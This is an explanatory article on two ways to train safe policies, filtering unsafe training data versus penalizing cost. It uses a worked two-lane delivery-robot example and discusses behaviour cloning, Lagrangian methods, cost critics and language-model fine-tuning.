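# Filtering unsafe training data or penalizing unsafe behaviour: two ways to train a safe policy

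## The two routes and the terms they use

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns a task from recordings of people or machines doing it. Engineers use it when showing the right behaviour is easier than writing a rule for it. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) trace its use from a 1988 self-driving experiment and early work on helicopter flight to current robots and game-playing programs, and count text-generating language models as another example.

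The recordings usually contain unwanted behaviour. Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran (2026) introduce the problem in *OSIL* with the example of human drivers who reach their destinations quickly, some of them by running red lights. Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) point out in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* that internet text includes falsehoods, insults, private details about living people and buggy code. A program that imitates all of this data will reproduce the bad parts about as often as they occur in it.

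Engineers have two main remedies. They can remove the unsafe examples and imitate the rest, or they can keep every example and add a penalty for unsafe behaviour to the training objective. Both aim to produce a program that does the task well without causing harm. Which one succeeds depends on details that need exact terms to describe.

### Policies, trajectories and behaviour cloning

A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each situation. Today it is usually a neural network, and it usually gives probabilities instead of a single choice. The notation π(a|s) means the probability that policy π takes action a in situation s. A trajectory is the recorded sequence of situations and actions in one episode. For a car, a trajectory might be one drive across town, with camera images and speed as the situations and steering and braking as the actions.

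Behaviour cloning is the simplest kind of imitation. It treats the record as a long list of prediction exercises: given this situation, which action comes next? The survey *Imitation Learning* (2021) gives the usual loss, the number that training makes as small as possible, as the average of −log π(a|s) over the data:

L(π) = −(1/N) Σ log π(aₖ|sₖ)

The sum runs over all N recorded pairs of situation and action. A pair adds nothing to the loss if the policy gives the recorded action probability 1, 0.69 if it gives it probability 0.5, and 4.6 if it gives it probability 0.01. If the record contains different actions for the same situation, the loss is lowest when the policy matches their frequencies, so an action that occurs 30 times out of 100 gets probability 0.3.

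The formula has no term for whether the action was a good idea. Foster and colleagues let the demonstrator be any policy, good or bad, and bound how far the clone's performance falls short of the demonstrator's. The bound shrinks as the number of trajectories n grows, in proportion to 1/n if the demonstrator always does the same thing in the same situation and to 1/√n in general. More data therefore brings the clone closer to the demonstrator, including its behaviour at red lights, whether or not that behaviour is safe.

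This is offline learning, in which training uses a fixed dataset and no new trials in the world. Robotics and driving researchers accept this serious restriction because trials can be expensive or dangerous. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, note that the learner has to work from trajectories that unknown policies produced. It cannot try a doubtful action to find out how dangerous it is, so it can learn about danger only from the dataset.

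### Reward, cost and the cost limit

Behaviour cloning doesn't require scores, but comparing policies does. Research on safe learning scores success at the task (reward) separately from violations of the safety rules (cost). Summing each over a trajectory τ gives a total reward R(τ) and a total cost C(τ).

The standard framework is the constrained Markov decision process. It consists of the possible situations and actions, the probabilities with which each action leads from one situation to the next, the probabilities of the starting situations, a reward function and a cost function. The problem is then to find the policy that solves

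maximize E[R(τ)] subject to E[C(τ)] ≤ κ

where E is the average over the trajectories that the policy produces. The number κ is the cost limit, the most cost that a policy may incur per episode on average and still count as safe. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (2026) still starts from this formulation. It adds a discount, so that later rewards and costs count for less, and a requirement that the new policy stay within a set distance of the one that produced the data. Burnwal and colleagues write the problem with several costs, each with its own limit.

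Subtracting the cost from the reward to get a single score requires someone to decide in advance how many units of reward an accident is worth. *Constrained Decision Transformer for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2023) gives driving as an example of a task that is hard to fit into a single reward function, because a good driving policy also has to respect traffic law and the physics of the car. People can more easily set a limit on the cost, such as the number of accidents per thousand trips that they will tolerate.

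The limit κ applies to the average cost across episodes, so with κ = 10, a policy may incur a cost of 30 in one episode if its cost is low enough in the others. Cost is never negative, so the only way to rule out every violation is to set κ to zero. To compare tasks with different limits, researchers use normalized cost, which is the policy's average cost divided by κ. A policy that averages 12 against a limit of 10 scores 1.2, and any policy that scores above 1 is considered unsafe.

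### Language models as policies

A language model fits the same description. The situation is the text so far, the action is the next word or piece of a word (a "token"), and the trajectory is a whole document or reply. Korbak and colleagues write the log-probability of a document as a sum over its tokens, each conditional on the tokens before it. Negated and averaged, this sum is the behaviour-cloning loss, so a model that learns to predict internet text is learning to imitate the people who wrote it.

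The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes how developers train such models in stages. In pretraining, the model processes billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months and acquires broad knowledge. Fine-tuning is later, smaller-scale training that shapes the model's behaviour. In supervised fine-tuning, the model still learns by imitation, but from a narrower dataset that the developers choose. Reinforcement learning instead gives the model positive feedback for desirable outputs and negative feedback for undesirable ones. The model normally generates these outputs itself during training, so an unsafe example is something the current policy has just done rather than an entry in a fixed dataset.

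The terms reward and cost carry over as well. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) had crowdworkers rank pairs of answers twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. The two rankings can conflict. For a question about how to become a serial killer, a complete, well-organized answer ranks higher for helpfulness, but a refusal ranks higher for harmlessness. The researchers trained a reward model on the first ranking and a cost model on the second, with added labels that marked each answer as safe or harmful. Their initial constraint required every response to every prompt to count as harmless. Because reinforcement learning could not easily guarantee that, they replaced it with a limit on expected cost, which a model can meet while still occasionally giving a harmful answer.

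### Filtering, penalizing and labelling

The two routes differ in the weight they give to unsafe examples. The training objective can be written as a sum of each example's log-probability times its weight. Plain behaviour cloning gives every example a weight of 1. Researchers call this BC-All when they train on the whole dataset.

Filtering gives unsafe examples weight 0. In the version that Korbak and colleagues tested, an automatic scorer rates each document, and the objective is the usual log-probability for documents above a threshold and zero for those below it. In practice they discarded the low-scoring documents and went through the rest several times to keep the total amount of training the same. In robot control, the counterpart is BC-Safe, which applies behaviour cloning only to trajectories whose total cost is at most κ. In both cases the policy receives no information about the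 deleted behaviour, including that it was judged unsafe.

Penalizing keeps the unsafe example and trains the policy away from it. The direct method is unlikelihood training, which Korbak and colleagues also tried. For text that scores below the threshold, training increases log(1 − π) for each token instead of log π, which lowers the token's probability. A coefficient sets the strength of the penalty. The effect resembles that of a negative weight, but with a literal negative weight the objective would keep increasing without limit as the probability approached zero, whereas log(1 − π) levels off once the probability is negligible.

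The indirect way goes through an estimate of cost, and the method of Burnwal and colleagues is a recent example. They start from a small set of trajectories known to be bad and a large mixed set whose trajectories vary in safety. Neither set comes with cost figures. So they first train a cost model to assign a higher total to trajectories from the bad set than to trajectories from the mixed one. From that model they train a cost critic, a learned estimate of the future cost that follows from an action. The policy then minimizes

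−(average of log π(a|s)) + α × (the critic's estimate for the policy's own action)

The first term is ordinary behaviour cloning on the mixed set, where unsafe trajectories keep their full weight of 1. Only the second term pushes the policy away from unsafe behaviour. The policy settles where the two terms balance, so the size of α matters. Here, α rises when the policy's actions appear to have a higher cost than the recorded ones and falls when they appear safer. Dai and colleagues use a Lagrange multiplier, λ, for the same purpose. It is a weight on cost that training raises while the policy exceeds its cost limit and lowers otherwise.

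A third option, labelling, keeps the unsafe examples at full weight but marks them as unsafe, so that the policy learns to produce either kind on request. Korbak and colleagues put a "good" or "bad" marker in front of each sentence or line of code, trained on everything, and then prompted the trained model with the "good" marker. In the Constrained Decision Transformer, Liu and colleagues replace the two markers with numbers. The operator gives the policy a target reward and cost for the steps that remain, such as a reward of 80 at a cost of at most 10. The operator can therefore choose the cost limit after training, while methods that train against a fixed limit κ have to retrain for each new one.

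All three methods change the policy itself, unlike blocking outputs after training, which is also often called "filtering". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes such a filter as one component of a finished system, where it detects and stops harmful inputs or outputs. The equivalent in robotics is a safety guard that overrides dangerous actions. If the guard is removed, the unsafe behaviour returns, because the policy never changed. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), an account of practice among leading AI developers, separates the methods in the same way: data filtering limits what a model can do, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning shape how it responds, and classifiers on inputs and outputs belong to detection and intervention. Developers can and do combine them. Korbak and colleagues argue for acting during training partly because, in earlier tests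 they cite, even the best output filters missed a large amount of undesirable text.

### A delivery robot with two lanes

A small invented example has just enough structure to separate the two routes. A delivery robot makes the same trip every day and chooses between two lanes. The fast lane earns a reward of 10 and leads to an accident with probability 0.2. The slow lane earns 6 and never leads to an accident. Each accident has a cost of 1. It does not reduce the reward, which only measures the delivery. The record holds 100 trips:

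| Lane | Accident | Trips | Reward per trip | Cost per trip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | No | 50 | 6 | 0 |
| Fast | No | 40 | 10 | 0 |
| Fast | Yes | 10 | 10 | 1 |

Half the recorded trips use the fast lane, so the behaviour cloning loss on the whole record is lowest when the policy takes that lane with probability 0.5. The average reward is then 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 6 = 8, and the average cost is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, or one accident in every ten trips. This policy just meets the safety limit if κ = 0.1, but if κ = 0.05 its normalized cost is 2, meaning twice the limit.

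The robot did exactly the same thing on the 40 fast trips that went well as on the ten that ended in accidents, and the outcomes differed only by luck. This problem also occurs in real datasets, where Liu and colleagues warn of "lucky" trajectories that have high reward and low cost although a poor policy produced them. A filter that deletes every trip with an accident keeps the 40 lucky trips as examples to imitate, while an accurate cost estimate uses all 50 fast trips and assigns a cost of 0.2 to the lane itself.

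## What a policy learns when unsafe examples are removed

Deleting the ten trips that ended in accidents leaves the delivery robot with 90 examples, 50 in the slow lane and 40 in the fast lane. Behaviour cloning matches frequencies, so the filtered policy takes the fast lane on 40 of 90 trips, or 44.4% of the time. Each fast-lane trip still has a 0.2 chance of an accident, so the policy's average cost is 0.444 × 0.2 = 0.089, or about one accident every 11 trips, even though its training data contained none. A policy cloned from the whole record has an average cost of 0.1. Filtering also lowers the average reward from 8 to 7.8.

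### How filtering changes the probability of an action

The same calculation works for any dataset. Let β(a|s) be the frequency with which action a follows situation s in the full record, and call a trajectory safe if its total cost is at most κ. With ample data, BC-Safe learns how often each action occurs in the safe trajectories that pass through s. By Bayes' rule, that frequency is

π(a|s) = β(a|s) × P(safe | s, a) / P(safe | s)

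Here P(safe | s, a) is the share of trajectories taking action a in situation s that ended safely, and P(safe | s) is the share of all trajectories passing through s that ended safely. For the fast lane, the formula gives 0.5 × 0.8 / 0.9 = 0.444. *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?* (Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues, 2022) derives the same expression for a filter that keeps the trajectories with the highest total reward.

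Filtering therefore eliminates only the actions that never ended safely. It makes other risky actions less common, but has the least effect on those that rarely cause accidents. If the fast lane led to an accident once in 100 trips instead of once in five, the filtered policy would still use it 49.7% of the time. The severity of the accident makes no difference, because the filter removes every trajectory over the limit, whether it is barely over or catastrophic.

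The probability of a safe ending also depends on what the recorded drivers did later. If most drivers who overtook a bus went on to run a red light, the filtered policy will overtake fewer buses, even if overtaking was harmless.

Collecting more of the same data does not help, since the formula already assumes an unlimited amount. A million trips in the same proportions would still produce a policy that uses the fast lane 44.4% of the time. Repeating the whole process would lower the cost. The robot would make new trips with the filtered policy, and its operators would again delete the accidents and clone the rest. Each round would multiply the ratio of fast to slow trips by 0.8. After five rounds, counting the first, the cost would be 0.049, just within a limit of 0.05. But the robot would have accidents along the way, and offline learning does not allow new trips.

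### Lucky outcomes

Lucky trips like the robot's 40 can mislead a policy much more than this. *You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) studies policies trained on trajectories labelled with their outcomes and then given a good outcome as the target. Like filtering, this method selects actions by how their trajectories ended.

In one example, a policy chooses between a sure payment of 1 and two gambles. The recorded data contain each choice equally often. Among the trajectories that earned exactly 1, two thirds took the sure payment and one third won a gamble that loses 2.5 on average. A policy cloned from these trajectories takes that gamble a third of the time, so it earns an average of −2.5 × 1/3 + 1 × 2/3 = −0.17 per attempt, even though every example it learned from earned 1 and it could always have taken the sure payment.

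In the selected trajectories, the gamble never loses. Paster and colleagues point out that no policy could produce such a dataset in the real environment, so treating it as expert demonstrations is a mistake. The robot's 90 remaining trips have the same defect, because they show a fast lane that gives a reward of 10 and never causes an accident. A learner that used them to maximize reward would take the fast lane every time, and its accident rate would be 0.2, twice that of the unfiltered clone. Cloning causes fewer accidents because it copies how often each action appears in the data instead of looking for the best action.

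Haroon and Fleming (2026), in *Certified Safety Curation*, measured a related effect on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot with a speed limit. Their filter had let through many unsafe trajectories. When they cloned only the half with the highest rewards, the average cost rose to 82, against a limit of 20.

The remedy is to judge actions by their risk instead of their outcome. For the robot, this means estimating each lane's accident rate from all 100 trips and deleting every trip in a lane that is too dangerous, including trips without accidents. The resulting policy always takes the slow lane, with a cost of 0 and a reward of 6. If κ = 0.05, this is stricter than necessary, because keeping 16 of the 50 fast trips, chosen regardless of outcome, would give a cost of 0.048 and a reward of almost 7.

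With this kind of filter, engineers have to estimate risk before they delete the unsafe data, because without the accident trips the fast lane's estimated risk would be zero. In a real dataset they also have to decide which actions count as the same, since no two drives contain identical situations. They would normally train a model to estimate risk, and this model does much the same job as the cost critic in a penalty method.

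Paster and colleagues developed a comparable remedy for rewards, called ESPER. It groups trajectories so that a trajectory's group does not help predict chance events. It then computes each group's average reward and trains the policy to act on a requested average. On a scale where the best possible policy averages 1, ESPER scored 1.0 in the gambling task, compared with −0.02 for a policy that used raw outcomes. The scores were 0.99 and 0.80 in Connect Four with a partly random opponent, and 0.81 and 0.57 in the puzzle game 2048.

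Gong, Kumar and Varakantham (2025), in *Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Trajectory Classification*, avoid the problem in another way. They train the policy as a classifier to give high scores to desirable trajectories and low scores to undesirable ones, and they put all unsafe trajectories in the undesirable set. The robot's ten accidents would then count against the fast lane instead of being removed from the data.

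How much luck matters depends on the task. Paster and colleagues note that the usual benchmarks, including simulated walking robots and Atari games, are deterministic or nearly deterministic, while driving a car and holding a conversation are not. Liu and colleagues assume in their analysis that a policy can reliably reproduce any trajectory in the dataset. Good results for filtering on these benchmarks are therefore weaker evidence about tasks in which the same action can end well or badly.

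### Good segments of bad trajectories

With a cost limit of zero, BC-Safe discards any trajectory that incurs a cost, even if most of the behaviour in it is useful. For example, it would discard an otherwise flawless half-hour drive across a city because the driver ran one red light. The share of trajectories discarded grows quickly with the length of the task. If each step has an independent 1% chance of incurring a cost, only 0.7% of 500-step trajectories incur no cost.

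Deleting whole trajectories can also remove the only examples of a necessary step. Brandfonbrener and colleagues give a minimal example, which can be pictured as a road map. Some trajectories start at A, and those that reach junction C always take the wrong turn there. Others start at B, reach C and take the correct turn. The best route from A follows the first group to C and then the second group from there. A filter that keeps only successful trajectories removes everything that starts at A, so the policy never learns how to get from A to C.

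Offline reinforcement learning can find the combined route even if no recorded trajectory contains all of it. It uses the fixed dataset to estimate how much reward will follow each action, and it prefers actions with high estimates rather than imitating the data. Most versions compute these estimates by dynamic programming, which works backwards one step at a time. The right turn at C gets a high estimate, and then so does moving from A to C, because it makes that turn possible.

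Keeping all trajectories and labelling them by outcome only partly solves this. Brandfonbrener and colleagues tested it with a simulated point that had to get around a wall. One policy trained this way did almost as well as dynamic programming when the recorded behaviour already led towards the place where the two segments met, but it failed once they added trajectories that headed in another direction from the same start.

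A filter can also cut trajectories into pieces and delete only the unsafe pieces. Haroon and Fleming tested this on 15 simulated robot tasks, with complete information about which pieces were unsafe. Policies cloned from the safe pieces stayed within the cost limit on two tasks, compared with 12 for policies cloned from whole safe trajectories. A likely reason is that a piece can incur no cost because it ends just before a crash, so the filter keeps the approach to the crash as an example to imitate.

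They also tried weighting each step by how safe it was. Even when they used exact costs instead of estimates, average costs reached 235 and 169 on two running robots, where the limit was 20. They attribute this to the fact that avoiding a hazard takes a coordinated series of actions, which step-by-step weights break up. On one navigation task, however, five of 11 such set-ups met the limit.

Kumar, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning Over Behavioral Cloning?*, analyse the choice between cloning and offline reinforcement learning more generally. For tasks in which the total reward has a fixed maximum, such as those a robot either completes or fails, they bound how far cloning falls short of the best policy. Leaving out logarithmic factors, the bound is

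(C − 1) × H/2 + S × H/N

where H is the effective length of the task, S is the number of possible situations and N is the amount of data. C measures how poorly the data cover the best policy's behaviour, and equals 1 if the best policy produced them. Filtering by reward lowers C by removing poor trajectories, but it also lowers N. The shortfall still grows in proportion to H. Offline reinforcement learning can reduce this to √H if the noisy data visit the important situations often enough. On a task with an effective length of 100, that means growth by a factor of 10 instead of 100.

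Experiments with a simulated robot arm suggest that failed attempts can be useful training data. On three grasping tasks, policies cloned from expert demonstrations succeeded 14.5%, 17.4% and 33.2% of the time. CQL, an offline reinforcement learning method, succeeded 85.7%, 90.3% and 92.4% of the time when trained on the same amount of data from a noisy expert that sometimes failed. The change of method explains only part of the gain, since carefully tuned CQL reached just 23.5%, 49.7% and 51.9% on the clean expert data. The rest came from training on the noisy data, which included failures.

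These results are limited evidence against filtering for safety. Kumar and colleagues measured task success but did not measure safety separately. They found that CQL without careful tuning often did no better than cloning, and they proved that no offline method can beat cloning in the worst case if the best policy produced all the data. Their case for reinforcement learning is strongest for long tasks with only a few critical moments, such as passing through a narrow doorway. In these tasks, the learner can use rewards to identify where precision matters, while cloning puts equal effort into copying every step.

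### Small errors and missing recoveries

Even a policy trained only on safe trajectories makes small errors, and each one can take it into situations that the demonstrators avoided. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, explain how such errors accumulate. If the policy errs with probability ε at each step in familiar situations, its first mistake may take it somewhere unfamiliar, where it may err at every remaining step. Over a task of T steps, the expected number of mistakes can therefore reach T²ε, compared with Tε if mistakes did not lead to further mistakes. With T = 100 and ε = 0.001, that is up to 10 mistakes instead of 0.1.

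Mistakes grow much more slowly if the policy can recover from them. Ross and colleagues' DAgger algorithm runs the current policy, asks the expert for the correct action in each situation the policy reaches, adds the answers to the dataset and trains again. The policy then has examples of how to recover from its own mistakes. DAgger requires an available expert and new trials, so it is not an offline method.

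Later work disagrees about how serious the problem is for ordinary cloning. Foster and colleagues prove that training with the logarithmic loss can reduce the growth of the shortfall from T² to T. Their result requires a demonstrator that always acts the same way in the same situation, and a single network that can represent the demonstrator's behaviour and is used at every step. After they rescaled the rewards, the shortfall did not grow with task length in their tests on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game.

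Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, object that this analysis does not suit continuous actions such as steering angles, because it assumes that the clone can match the expert's exact action. That is possible with a finite list of choices but not with a continuous range. They construct control problems in which the error of any smooth, deterministic imitator grows exponentially with the length of the task, even though the physical system tends to settle down after a disturbance. These are worst cases, and more complex policies can avoid them, for example by committing to several actions at a time. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) also distinguishes mild error growth for discrete actions from severe growth in continuous control. Language models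 belong to the milder case because they choose from a finite list of tokens.

Simchowitz and colleagues also prove that plain cloning works if the expert's trajectories are spread out enough to cover the states near the usual path. Filtering can reduce that spread. BC-Safe keeps a close call that incurs no cost. But if a car crosses a line, exceeds the cost limit and then returns to its lane, BC-Safe removes the whole drive, including the correction worth learning.

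Some datasets lack recoveries even before filtering. *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* (2026) gives the example of people steering robots by remote control, who may stop recording or step in when a collision is about to happen, so the dataset contains only safe trajectories. *Safe-Support Q-Learning* (2026) clones a policy from data with no unsafe states, but warns that the clone is not strictly safe because it may stray from those data when it runs. The method therefore uses the clone only to restrict the training of another policy.

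In *ChauffeurNet*, Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale (2018) at the self-driving company Waymo trained a network on about 60 days of real expert driving that included no collisions. The network handled stop signs and ordinary lanes, but it sometimes got stuck behind a car parked on a narrow street or hit it.

They responded by creating the missing situations from recorded drives. They shifted the car's position at the midpoint by up to half a metre in each direction, turned it by up to 60 degrees, and fitted a smooth path back to the original destination. Some of the altered paths hit other vehicles or left the road. The team gave altered examples a tenth of the weight of real ones so that the network would not learn to swerve. They also added penalties to the training loss for any overlap between the car's predicted position and other objects or areas off the road. In the final version, they switched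 off the imitation part of the loss for a random half of the examples, so those examples trained the network only through the penalties and some supporting prediction tasks.

Bansal and colleagues tested each addition on 20 simulated variations of each situation. The car trained by pure imitation never recovered when it started a curve off-centre. Adding the altered paths raised the recovery rate to 50%, and giving imitation less weight relative to the penalties raised it to 100%. With the parked car, every version except the final one crashed about half the time, even the one with the altered paths and penalties that still imitated at full weight. The final version crashed in 10% of cases. It did worse behind a slow-moving car, where it twice grazed the edge of the road while trying to pass.

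The experiment does not separate the effect of the penalty from that of the new data, and it includes only 20 variations. It does show that removing unsafe behaviour from the training data is not enough to make a policy avoid it. The purely imitative network predicted the recorded expert's path better than the final network did but drove far worse, so a low cloning loss on safe data is poor evidence of safe driving.

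### Less data

Filtering also leaves fewer examples of everything else. In Foster and colleagues' analysis, keeping a tenth of the trajectories makes the bound on the policy's shortfall ten times as large for a demonstrator that always does the same thing in the same situation, and about three times as large in general. Brandfonbrener and colleagues similarly point out that filtering by reward discards poor trajectories, which labelling can use to learn how the environment works.

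A shortage of data can make a policy less safe as well as less capable. On Swimmer, a simulated swimming robot with a cost limit of 20, Haroon and Fleming trained a policy to imitate a selection of trajectories, 14.5% of which were unsafe, and its average cost was 58.9. With a larger selection from the same ranking, the average cost was 14.6. BC-Safe, whose training set contained no unsafe trajectories, averaged 36.8. The results varied so much between training runs that the order of the three is uncertain, but removing all unsafe trajectories from the training set did not guarantee a safe policy.

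### When filtering is enough

Filtering works best when chance plays little part in the outcome. Brandfonbrener and colleagues prove a bound for filtering by reward that carries over to BC-Safe if each step's cost lies between 0 and 1 and one counts 1 minus that cost as its reward. With unlimited data, the policy's average cost exceeds κ by at most

ε × (1/α + 2) × T²

where ε is the highest probability that a step departs from its usual result, α is the smallest share of safe trajectories from any situation, and T is the number of steps. In a fully deterministic environment ε is zero, so the policy stays within the limit. In a task of 100 steps where at least half of the trajectories are safe, a one-in-100,000 chance of an unusual result at each step allows an excess of up to 0.4.

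BC-Safe also has a margin of safety, because every trajectory it trains on meets the limit, while the policy has to meet it only on average. If the costs of the remaining trajectories are spread evenly between 0 and κ, their average is κ/2, which leaves room for some bad luck and copying errors. This may help explain why BC-Safe met the limit on 12 of Haroon and Fleming's 15 tasks despite the problems above.

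The filter does not have to be perfect when the policy is trained by cloning, because cloning averages over the selected trajectories and the safe majority outweighs the rest. Haroon and Fleming developed a procedure that ranks trajectories by estimated safety, then checks 200 randomly chosen ones to decide how many to keep. It has at most a 10% chance of approving a selection that is more than 25% unsafe. When they relaxed the 25% to 40%, cloning still produced a safe policy from 22 of 24 approved selections. The Constrained Decision Transformer, which aims for a requested reward, broke the limit at least once on every navigation task. A method that aims for high reward tends to pick out the unsafe trajectories that earned it.

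The safe examples also have to be plentiful and cover the situations the policy will meet, including those it reaches through its own errors. On two of the 15 tasks, policies cloned from exactly the safe trajectories still had average costs of 32.9 and 44.2, above the limit of 25. Haroon and Fleming conclude that the data as a whole was at fault on these tasks, since no selection of trajectories produced a safe policy.

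## What a cost penalty does during training

A penalty method keeps all 100 of the delivery robot's trips in the data, so it can estimate a cost of 0.2 for the fast lane and 0 for the slow lane. Training then searches for the policy with the highest reward among those whose expected cost stays within the limit.

### Finding the price of an accident

The usual technique is the Lagrangian method, which combines the reward, the cost and the limit in a single score:

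E[R] − λ × (E[C] − κ)

Training alternates between two updates. It first changes the policy to increase the score while the Lagrange multiplier λ stays fixed. As Lee, Paduraru and colleagues (2022) explain in *COptiDICE*, this step is ordinary reinforcement learning with λ times the cost subtracted from the reward. Training then changes λ:

λ ← max(0, λ + η × (E[C] − κ))

Here η is a small step size. The process settles when the policy is exactly at the limit, or when it is below the limit and λ has reached zero.

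The multiplier is the price of one unit of cost, measured in reward. Engineers choose only κ, and training finds the price.

For the robot, let p be the probability of taking the fast lane. The average reward is 6 + 4p and the average cost is 0.2p. With κ = 0.05, the robot may use the fast lane at most 25% of the time, which gives a reward of 7. The score is

6 + 4p − λ × (0.2p − 0.05) = 6 + 0.05λ + (4 − 0.2λ) × p

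When λ is below 20, the last term is positive and the best policy always takes the fast lane; above 20, it always takes the slow lane. At exactly 20, the two lanes score the same, because the fast lane's extra reward of 4 equals the penalty for 0.2 accidents at 20 per accident.

The indifference causes a practical problem. Suppose each round of training finds the best policy for the current λ. That policy uses only one lane. While it takes the fast lane, its cost is 0.15 above the limit, so λ rises. Once λ passes 20, the policy switches to the slow lane and its cost is 0.05 below the limit, so λ falls at a third of the rate it rose. Over many rounds, the policy takes the fast lane a quarter of the time on average, which is correct. But engineers who stop training at an arbitrary moment get either a policy with four times the permitted cost or one that never uses the fast lane.

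Smaller policy updates reduce these swings. *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods* (2019) describes the common practice of updating the policy and λ in parallel, because training the policy to completion before each change in λ can take too much computation. The policy still has to change faster than λ so that it has time to respond to each new value. *SafeRL-Kit* (2022), which evaluates such methods for autonomous driving, uses a much larger step size for the policy than for λ.

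### Estimating the cost of an action

The robot makes one decision per trip, so counting accidents is enough. In longer tasks, the cost of an action may come much later. A driver who brakes too late on a wet road may hit something three seconds afterwards. The cost critic, written Q_c(s, a), therefore estimates all the cost that follows if the policy takes action a in situation s and then continues as usual.

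Each recorded step contains a situation s, an action a, an immediate cost c and the next situation s′. Training moves Q_c(s, a) towards the target

c + γ × Q_c(s′, a′)

where a′ is the action that the current policy would take in s′, and γ is a discount slightly below 1. A recorded collision first raises the estimate for the action just before it. Later passes through the data raise the estimates for the actions that led there.

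The dataset supplies everything in this formula except a′. As Xu, Zhan and Zhu (2021) explain in *Constraints Penalized Q-learning for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, the policy has to act differently from the recorded drivers to be safer than them, so in some situations it will choose an action that nobody in the dataset took. The critic, a neural network, still estimates a value for that action by extrapolating from others. Offline training has no new trials in which the policy could take the action and the result could correct the estimate, so a wrong estimate stays in the target and spreads to earlier steps.

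*Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Tang and colleagues, 2024) shows that errors in the critic's cost estimates tend to make risky policies look safe. Suppose two actions both have a true cost of 10, and the critic's estimate for each is equally likely to be 8 or 12. The estimates are right on average, but a policy that picks the action with the lower estimate will find an 8 three times out of four, so the average estimate for its choice is 9. This error grows with the number of actions to choose from.

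Wu and colleagues measured the effect in a standard reinforcement learning algorithm with a Lagrange multiplier added. They compared the critic's cost estimates with the costs the policy incurred over 100 episodes. In both tasks they present, the estimates were far too low and the policy did poorly at staying within the limit. The algorithm learned partly from old data, but it could also run new trials to correct its estimates, which an offline method cannot do.

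To correct this, Wu and colleagues train several critics from different starting weights and use the average of their estimates plus a multiple of the standard deviation. The estimates differ most for actions with little data, so the estimated cost of those actions rises. This makes the policy safer, but it also rules out some good actions because they are rare. To recover some of the lost reward, Wu and colleagues add a term that strengthens the penalty when the estimated cost is over the limit and weakens it when the cost is under. The policy then fluctuates less and gathers more data near the limit, which brings the critics' estimates closer together. Offline, the policy gathers no data, so the estimates can't converge this way.

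### Why errors in cost matter more than errors in reward

If the critic misjudges the accident risk of the fast lane, the Lagrangian method enforces the limit on the critic's wrong estimate instead of the true risk. The table shows the result for a limit of 0.05 when the true accident risk is 0.2.

| Estimated risk in the fast lane | λ at which the lanes tie | Share of trips in the fast lane | Reward | True cost |
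|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 40 | 50% | 8 | 0.1 |
| 0.2 | 20 | 25% | 7 | 0.05 |
| 0.4 | 10 | 12.5% | 6.5 | 0.025 |

An estimate of 0.1 leads to twice the permitted cost. An estimate of 0.4 leaves half of the permitted cost unused and lowers the reward by 0.5. During training all three policies look equally good, because each has an estimated cost of exactly 0.05. Such errors can arise by chance, even without a faulty network. If the true risk is 0.2, about one in 20 records of 50 fast trips would show five or fewer accidents, giving an estimate of 0.1 or less.

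Errors in the reward estimates do much less harm. If the estimates for both lanes are too high by 5, the lanes appear to earn 15 and 11 instead of 10 and 6. The difference is still 4, so the policy doesn't change. If training underestimates the difference as 2, λ settles at 10 instead of 20, but the robot still takes the fast lane on 25% of trips.

The same kind of constant error in the cost estimates changes the policy. Adding 0.05 to the estimates for both lanes makes the slow lane alone use up the whole limit, so the robot can never take the fast lane. Adding more makes every policy appear to break the limit, and λ rises forever. Subtracting 0.05 from both allows 50% fast driving. Wu and colleagues and Lee and colleagues attribute this difference to κ. Maximizing reward requires only that better actions get higher estimates, whereas the update of λ compares the estimated cost with κ, which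 is fixed.

BC-Safe avoids this problem when the dataset includes costs, because it needs no critic, but it is exposed to lucky outcomes instead.

### Applying the penalty offline

A simple offline method adds a second constraint that keeps the policy close to the recorded behaviour, where the critic is more reliable. Xu and colleagues argue that the two constraints can conflict. Suppose the robot took the fast lane on 50% of its recorded trips. If the policy has to stay within ten percentage points of that figure, it must take the fast lane at least 40% of the time, which brings its cost to at least 0.08 and makes a limit of 0.05 impossible to meet. Removing the unsafe data would resolve the conflict, but Xu and colleagues object that this would also remove the high-reward behaviour in that data.

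BCQ-Lag applies the Lagrangian method to BCQ, an offline reinforcement learning algorithm. BCQ trains a model to propose actions like the recorded ones, adjusts the proposals slightly, and favours those with a high estimated reward. BCQ-Lag also penalizes their estimated cost, with a weight that adapts during training. Its actions stay close to the recorded ones, but some of those are unsafe, and the method has no way to correct cost estimates that are too low. In tests by Xu and colleagues, its results rose and fell repeatedly during training. A similar method, with one weight for cost and another for distance from the data, did worse. The two weights rose alternately, and the reward lost influence.

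CPQ, proposed by Xu and colleagues, treats unfamiliar actions as unsafe. A separate model of the recorded behaviour flags actions missing from the data, and training pushes the cost estimates for these actions up to about 1.5 times the limit, deliberately distorting the cost critic. In early experiments, the usual penalty of λ times the cost worked badly with the distorted estimates, so CPQ only checks whether an action's estimated cost exceeds the limit. If it does, the action gets a value of zero; otherwise, it keeps its estimated reward. The policy then maximizes this value. The rule relies on Xu and colleagues' assumption that rewards are never negative, because otherwise a value of zero could make an unsafe action attractive.

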